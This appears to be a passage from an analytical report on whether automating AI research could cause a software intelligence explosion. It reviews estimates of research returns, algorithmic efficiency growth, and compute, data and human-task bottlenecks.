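Even with full automation, progress can slow down because r is below one, as in the stalling lab. Under the three-term condition, it can also slow down when r is above one. Suppose r is 1.5 for research effort as a whole, and AI does every task that human researchers used to do, but research also needs a lot of computing power for experiments. A 1% gain in efficiency might then raise total research effort by only 0.5%. The product is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, which is below one, so progress slows down.

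With an r of 2.5, the same 0.5% would give 1.25, and progress would accelerate even with no new staff or chips. AI wouldn't have to do all the work. People might still choose the research directions while AI writes the code and runs the tests, as long as a 1% gain in efficiency still adds 0.5% to the total effort.

Such an acceleration is fragile, however. Each improvement adds AI labour but not people, so the tasks that only people can do would increasingly slow the rest of the work. If the 0.5% fell to 0.3%, the product would drop to 0.75 and the acceleration would end. To keep it going, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, or researchers would have to find ways around them.

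So full automation has no special place in the mathematics. It matters in practice because human labour can no longer run short, and because the middle term becomes easier to think about. Many forecasts start from full automation for these reasons, even though the threshold for acceleration could come earlier, later or not at all.

### What the simple model leaves out

The condition r > 1 is only as good as the model behind it, in which a good deal is missing:

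- λ and β never change. In reality, Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below one eventually, because software can't improve without limit on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody knows how far off that is.
- Research needs nothing but labour. There is no need for experimental compute or for new data.
- AI does every research task. No leftover human work holds anything up.
- Twice the efficiency always means twice the research labour. That is reasonable if better algorithms let a lab run more copies of the same AI, but much less certain if they make the AI smarter. Chan and colleagues remark that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence.
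- Improvements arrive smoothly and take effect at once, with no waiting for a training run to finish.
- Growth follows a fixed power of A. Ord considers a different formula, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A. It could hold if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. Progress would then accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date.
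- The stock of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes. No company spends its AI earnings on more chips, though Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that loops through the economy can help to offset diminishing returns. No government slows the work down either.

Accounting for experiments, training runs and unautomated tasks would make acceleration look less likely than r suggests, while accounting for smarter researchers and extra chips would make it look more likely. An explosion could therefore fail to follow automation at an r of 1.2, or follow it at an r of 0.8.

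The equation itself may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth and far more research labour than that evidence covers. Some problems must be solved one after another, however many researchers are available, and no constant value of λ can represent that. The equation is probably most reliable for the first few doublings after automation, when AI research would still somewhat resemble today's research.

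## How much progress does extra AI research effort buy?

Whether automated AI research would keep speeding up depends largely on whether the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Nobody can observe r directly, so researchers estimate it by dividing the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubled over a past period by the number of times research inputs doubled. If both tripled every year, each would double about 1.6 times a year, and r would be 1.

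This shortcut works only if efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate. If growth was speeding up during the years measured, the ratio comes out lower than the true r, and if growth was slowing down, it comes out higher. Suppose the true r is 2, and a lab with a stable number of staff starts doubling its staff every year. The lab's efficiency will eventually double twice a year, but it might double only once in the first year, so an estimate from that year would put r at 1.

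Staff numbers at leading labs began to grow rapidly only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Tadepalli averages four efficiency estimates and divides the result by staff growth since then. Three of the estimates go back to about 2012, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match.

### Measuring efficiency

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from the part of progress that extra compute doesn't explain. They work out how performance rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same, then compare this with how much performance actually rose. Suppose a new model performs as well as last year's algorithms would have with 12 times the compute, but its developer used only 4 times as much. The remaining factor of 3 is the gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left after accounting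 for labour and capital. The remainder also includes any measurement errors, such as those caused by a bad guess about how much compute a company used, or by a developer tuning its model to do well on the test.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) describes two methods for estimating how fast AI efficiency grows. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify, so the estimate can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies that efficiency grows 244-million-fold a year.

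The other method is to fit a statistical model of compute, performance and time to many AI models at once. Its estimates are less erratic, but it needs stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could have inflated the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

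The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. By Tadepalli's account, they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. With updated data, the interval for yearly efficiency growth is 1.5 to 64 times. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different statistical model and estimated growth of about 3.5 times a year, with an interval from 2 to about 40.

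Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations to see how much compute each one saved. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier, while Ho puts the frontier figure at 2.23. Experiments like these avoid guesswork about what companies did, but the largest used around 10^18 calculations and the frontier figure is for 10^23, so it relies on the trend continuing over a further hundred-thousand-fold increase. (If the savings grow with scale, they may also depend on compute continuing to grow, which is a separate problem for a software intelligence explosion.)

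Ho's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It is higher partly because it includes post-training, the later stages where developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Most estimates largely miss post-training because public data on its compute are scarce. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next.

These differences are large enough to put r on either side of the threshold. The last column below assumes that research inputs triple every year.

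| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Method | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 times | Retraining older designs | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.5 times | The same, extrapolated | 0.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | Statistical model | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | Statistical model | 1.1 |
| Ho | 10 times | Judgement from several studies | 2.1 |

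Ho's interval alone would give an r from 0.6 to 3.6. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would give an r of 3.7. It draws a line for each of several performance levels and combines the lines with subjective weights.

A simple comparison gives some support to the middle of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this represents a gain of two to five times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three similar estimates: the eight-month halving time, about four times a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about three times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But Amodei's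 figure is a guess, and the one from *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

### Training models or running them?

*The Price of Progress* tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. That cost has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because hardware has become cheaper and sellers compete. Better algorithms account for the remaining threefold drop a year, though Tadepalli gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for one of the benchmarks.

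The compute needed to run an AI matters because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency instead, and that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for training and running AI.

Training efficiency and running efficiency could grow at rates that differ by a factor of two. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an innovation that halves a model's size with no loss of ability. The smaller model needs half as much compute to run but a quarter as much to train, because it also needs less data. If all progress were like this, training efficiency would double twice each time the number of AI researchers doubled, so an r of 1.5 measured by training efficiency would be 0.75 measured by the size of the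 workforce. Eth and Davidson expect the two efficiencies to grow at roughly similar rates, since some other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model. The threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* fits that expectation, but it comes from a short period and a small set of models.

### What counts as research effort?

Growth in research effort, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli. If efficiency tripled each year, r is 1.3 using OpenAI's growth rate and more than 5 using the sector's.

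Counting only a lab's own staff leaves out outsiders whose ideas it uses. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique from computer vision research that was later used in language models. If outside research helped but grew more slowly than the labs, using the lab figure underestimates r. Counting everybody, however, includes too many people. Eth and Davidson estimate that hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, but that the vast majority aren't working on the most capable systems. The true figure is probably in between, and closer to the labs' figure if outside work has become less useful to them. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the labs' figures are rough, because they cover all employees and not just researchers.

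Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute as a research input. Labs spend heavily on experiments, so it seems odd to credit all the progress to people. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, reasoning that a sensible company would shift money between people and chips until an extra dollar spent on either produced the same progress. Companies may misjudge this, in which case the weights reflect what they believe each input contributes rather than what it actually contributes.

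Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. Combining this with staff growth gives total input growth of about 3.2-fold a year and lowers r from 1.3 to just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues get almost exactly 1 by assuming that efficiency and inputs both tripled each year. They leave out the compute that labs use to run AI researchers because nobody outside the labs knows how much they use. That omission is becoming harder to defend, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

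Including compute has a second and larger effect, because the stock of chips stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, doubling it alone achieves about a third as much as doubling both labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut all their estimates of r to below one. The right size of the cut depends on how well AI researchers could manage with fewer experiments, or with experiments that use less compute.

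### Published values of r

The best data come from computer chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteer developers measure how much each update improves its play. The study converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect (Epoch AI, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*). It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

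| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Published papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Published papers |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 | Human researchers |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff at leading labs |

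The ranges for chess and Tadepalli are 95% intervals, and those for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals. Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, was even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Most of these central values are above one, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Outside chess, researchers usually have only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so they can't check whether the model fits how progress varied from year to year. Erdil and colleagues found medians above one in four other areas of software, but each relies on a single average, so Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result. The chess result has its own drawback, because a count of tests may reflect computing power more than human thought.

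The estimates also use overlapping data. Ho and Whitfill's value for language models relies on the threefold yearly gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, and Tadepalli's average includes the same study. If the true gain is tenfold, Ho expects published values of r to rise "several-fold". The calculated increase is smaller, because tenfold growth contains only 2.1 times as many doublings as threefold growth, but it would still raise an r of 1.89 to about 4.

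Eth and Davidson's range depends on judgement about which fields resemble future AI. The studies they collected give very different doubling times for efficiency, such as 25 days for the video game Dota and 16 months for image recognition. In a study of algorithms in general, nearly half of the types barely improved. Eth and Davidson put the most weight on language models, where they had estimated doubling times of about 8 months for training efficiency and about 4 months for the efficiency of running the models. They settled on roughly 6 months for both.

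Software research seems to offer better returns than most other research. Epoch AI cites values of r of only 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. The published figures for AI support little more than an r of probably around one or two, before any correction for fixed compute.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Part of what these studies call algorithmic progress may have little to do with algorithms. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Yet their designs are fairly similar. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress comes from better data.

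Ho sets out Millidge's evidence. Early developers trained on messy web text, while later ones filter it, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other AI models, often to teach particular skills. They also pay a lot for data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Microsoft's Phi models are an example of how much carefully made data can improve a small model.

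Training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, can reduce training compute by an especially large amount. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation therefore makes training look more efficient than it is, and it is more useful for copying existing abilities with little compute than for reaching new ones.

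Ho finds Millidge's argument persuasive but incomplete, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and AI-written data and still found very fast progress. But if Millidge is even partly right, estimates of r leave out what labs spend on data, which neither staff numbers nor published papers capture. If that spending grew faster than staff did, so did true research inputs, and r is lower than estimated.

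The role of data progress after automation is harder to predict. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, since each bad page can be removed only once. They are more hopeful about practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because AI might design these itself. Ho thinks better environments alone might drive an intelligence explosion.

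### Would AI researchers get the same returns?

All these values of r come from research done mostly by people. To apply them to an automated lab, Cunningham and colleagues must assume that extra AI effort would be as productive as the same amount of extra human effort.

Current AI agents don't seem to meet that assumption. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of how well people and agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR estimated that each 1% improvement in speed took roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take everything within reach and gain little by searching for longer.

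The evidence is thin, since the agents' curve comes from a single run on one narrow task. It also describes AI that can't yet do everything a researcher does, and fully automated research should be able to find more of the available ideas. Even then, a million copies of the same model might miss the same ideas, which would make r lower than the human record suggests. More intelligent AI could make r higher if it found ideas that no number of today's researchers would.

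### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the published values held after full automation and nothing else intervened. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

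The weakest part of this calculation is the λ of 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make monthly progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. λ and β are hard to estimate separately from an average growth rate, so it makes sense to try other values with the same ratio. With r unchanged at about 1.39 but λ at 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With λ at 0.5, it takes 44 months and a roughly 16-million-fold rise in efficiency.

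The starting pace matters too. A first doubling in 4.5 months means that efficiency grows more than sixfold a year, about twice the rate behind Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models. At threefold a year, with Chan and colleagues' other numbers, the speed-up would take nearly two and a half years. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers. They also use central values throughout. At the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, where r is 0.73, progress would slow down with every doubling and the tenfold speed-up would never happen.

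## Would limited computing power or data stop it?

Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold speed-up counts only research labour. But AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works until they test it, and tests need chips. Adding a million AI researchers would not add any chips. A lab could use its chips better for a while, for example by planning experiments more carefully and stopping failures early. After that, progress would slow because each new discovery would take more experiments as ideas got harder to find. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but argues that there is a good chance it wouldn't matter until late in the process.

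### A ceiling on speed

How much extra labour could achieve on fixed chips depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

pace of progress = (α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is experimental compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. We can measure E, L and the pace as multiples of today's levels. The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so it is below one exactly when ρ is below zero.

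Davidson works through an example with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2. The chips stay fixed, so E is 1. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 0.5 for compute in the brackets. The pace of progress therefore can't exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, however much AI labour is added.

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
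|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A ceiling of 32 would still allow a year of progress in under twelve days. That pace wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Suppose efficiency now triples every year and β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency halves the pace. A lab that started at the ceiling would be back at today's pace after five doublings, but by then it would have made more than three years of progress in less than eleven months, which many people would call an explosion.

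The objection is much stronger if ρ is −0.4, roughly the value that one study found for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Critics at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, argued that at this value an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

Davidson doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula at such extremes, which is as good a reason to distrust a high ceiling as a low one. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of.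 Fast AI researchers might do this in weeks rather than the years a factory might need.

The economic data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but they make it harder to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only twofold or sixfold. Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that training efficiency could rise 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

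### Two answers from the same four companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI labs, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution in the labs themselves in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

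The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if chips can easily replace people, but will hardly change the mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage rise in compute per researcher for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

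When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in raw calculations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The price of a calculation had fallen steeply relative to wages, and the labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the two were complements, the labs would have put more of the savings into hiring.

They then tried counting experiments instead of calculations, because researchers may learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. On this view, the labs spent more on compute because they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate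 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers have opposite implications for an explosion:

- **Elasticity above one.** Acceleration continues as long as r is above one, as in the simple model with no experiments.
- **Elasticity of exactly one.** Only labour's share of r counts. This is the case in which Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates to a third.
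- **Elasticity below one.** Acceleration can't continue for ever unless ideas get easier to find, and then human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. Even for a single year, the split between research and training compute depends on what counts as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that labs also spend compute on trial runs, AI-written data and models they never release.

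The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The difference might not matter for a long time, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace.

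Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The choice between the two estimates depends on whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow, and they say this is unclear.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If researchers can learn from small experiments, better algorithms ease the compute bottleneck. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips and train a test model of any given ability with half the compute, so labour and experiments would grow together. But if every test has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, the number of tests stays the same.

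Davidson argues that history is evidence against the need for experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If AI progress depended on them, it should have slowed, but it didn't.

Josephson (2025) replies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that "small" experiments have grown too. Leading labs now run them on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which would have been a lot of computing power a few years ago. Experiments of this size may be enough to find the best algorithms without constant frontier-scale runs. This explanation fits the record as well as Davidson's, but it gives less reason to expect an explosion, because labs with a fixed stock of chips could enlarge these experiments only by running fewer of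 them.

Some direct evidence supports Davidson. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But this count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough, and among the innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year.

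Small experiments can also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should mostly build bigger models and increase the training data more slowly. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the 2020 study's small models and partly to avoidable errors, such as not counting some of each model's parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with only a few million parameters follow predictable trends if researchers tune them rigorously, but it recommends caution in extending those trends to larger models. AI researchers with plenty of time could do a lot of this tuning.

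At the pessimistic extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. If compute grows more slowly, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows more slowly. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, and it is hard to reconcile with how much labs pay their best researchers.

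### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

A lab with plenty of good ideas and ways to test them using little compute might still be unable to use those ideas, because some algorithms save a much larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM.

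Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend held up to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which is less than the best models used, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much as even an early version of the Transformer. Most of the other changes they tested each saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every size.

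Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch to the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's advice made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Like their growth rate for frontier models, this figure relies on a long extrapolation from small experiments. It also leaves out improvements in data and everything after 2023. Josephson's review of published work also found that the largest gains came from the Transformer and its relatives. In small-scale tests, three techniques that help at any size together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only about 3.5.

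This is a problem for estimates of r, because efficiency can seem to improve when nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a lab that keeps the same modern Transformer design but trains a larger model every year. Its algorithms appear to get about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. If growing compute produced much of the measured progress, research contributed less, and r is lower when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r from 1.4 to 0.7, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

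Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme equation to show how progress might stall. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (T). In the extreme version, it is T times either A or T, whichever is smaller. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 changes nothing, because the better algorithms only help in training runs larger than the lab can afford.

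An AI company could make its biggest training run somewhat larger without buying chips, by taking chips away from experiments. Final training runs may use only a small part of the company's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. But the company could only do this once, and it would then run fewer experiments.

A more hopeful reply, also from Cunningham and colleagues, is that labs found algorithms suited to large scale because they were looking for them. Labs expected more compute every year and had little reason to spend years perfecting small training runs. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that made better use of what they had, a shift economists call directed technical change. University labs already do this to some extent.

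The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial test case, because US export controls limited its access to the best chips. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. So a shortage of chips can push researchers to use them more efficiently. But 2.8 million chip-hours is still a very large training run, and the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

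We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because labs chose their algorithms while compute was growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes the question of how algorithms would improve with total compute held constant, which is what we want to know, from the easier questions that researchers can answer with data. Until someone tests this more directly, it seems wrong either to apply historical values of r to a fixed stock of chips without reducing them or to assume that everything that depended on scale in the past always will.

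### Running short of data

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. According to Forethought, limits on the amount and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger training runs. These limits could delay full automation of AI research, especially since there is plenty of computer code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research judgement.

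Once AI has automated the research, the amount of text matters less, because better algorithms get the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Data quality is a harder problem. Filtering text and paying experts can bring data up to the standard of the best human work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. But developers can't collect data that is better than the best human work.

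AI would then have to produce better training material than any it had seen. It could think about a problem for a long time and train on its best answer, so that the next version reached that answer more quickly. It could also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. Many problems in mathematics and programming are also easier to check than to solve, so a system can learn from problems it can't yet solve reliably.

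But Forethought notes that models often learn less from AI-written data than from human writing, and that mixing in some human text often works better than using AI text alone. The problem would be worse for new inventions. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and the AI might be worse than people at using its own invention until it had generated a large and varied set of examples, which would take compute.

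Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion, probably by no more than a factor of two, but not to stop progress from speeding up, because each new generation of AI would face the same handicap. At the runaway lab described earlier, successive doublings of efficiency took 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If data problems made each doubling 50% longer, they would take about 18, 13, 9 and 6 months, so progress would still accelerate.

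That only works if the handicap stays the same. If it grew by 50% with every doubling, the times would be 18, 19, 20 and 21 months, and progress would slow down. This might happen if AI used up the problems with quick, reliable answers and had to learn more from problems whose answers are slow or unreliable. Even in AI research, it can take months of experiments to find out whether a promising direction was worth pursuing.

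Outside AI research, slow feedback is more common. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a narrow acceleration, concentrated in areas such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Forethought is more optimistic, because an explosion might produce AI that learns from as few examples as people do. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to draw on. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would still automate most work within a year of the explosion. But recording more people can't speed up lessons that depend on long-term results. For example, four months of recordings from 1,000 doctors would include a huge number of treatment decisions, but wouldn't show which patients were still healthy five years later.

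## Does AI have to take over every research task first?

Human researchers could also become a bottleneck. If AI can do only some of the research, people have to do the rest at human speed. As in Thorstad's example, if nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest doesn't speed up, the same staff can get at most ten times as much done.

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this problem in a model of the whole economy. When some tasks become very cheap, the tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of the total cost, until they determine how fast the whole economy grows. This is called the Baumol effect, and Tadepalli says it is why the three economists emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

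Tadepalli adapts their kind of model to AI research and finds that an intelligence explosion doesn't require full automation. People can keep doing some of the work for ever, as long as their share of it shrinks fast enough and the supply of AI labour also grows.

### Two conditions

The model divides AI research into many tasks and keeps the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. AI can then improve in two ways:

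- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much AI gets done on those tasks with each unit of inference compute.

The gain from both depends on how well one task can make up for another. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the tenfold limit holds. But labs can often adapt. When coding and testing take very little effort, a lab can try a hundred ideas instead of having someone think hard about which three to try.

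Tadepalli represents this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks. When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula is fairly simple:

research effort = 1 ÷ (s² ÷ x + (1 − s)²)

Here s is the share of tasks AI can do, and x is the amount of AI labour the chips can supply, as a multiple of the human labour. Research effort is a multiple of what the people could do alone. (If AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread too thin, people go back to helping with them, and the total is simply 1 + x.)

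| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times as much AI labour as human | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

Neither efficiency nor capability is enough on its own. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, total effort levels off at 100 times the human level, however much AI labour there is. And with only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

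The ceiling for 90% automation is 100 here, rather than ten, because tasks can partly replace one another. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the whole economy, and that value, 0.61, would raise the ceiling to about 370. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to other fields, from cancer treatment to software. The gain in each field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

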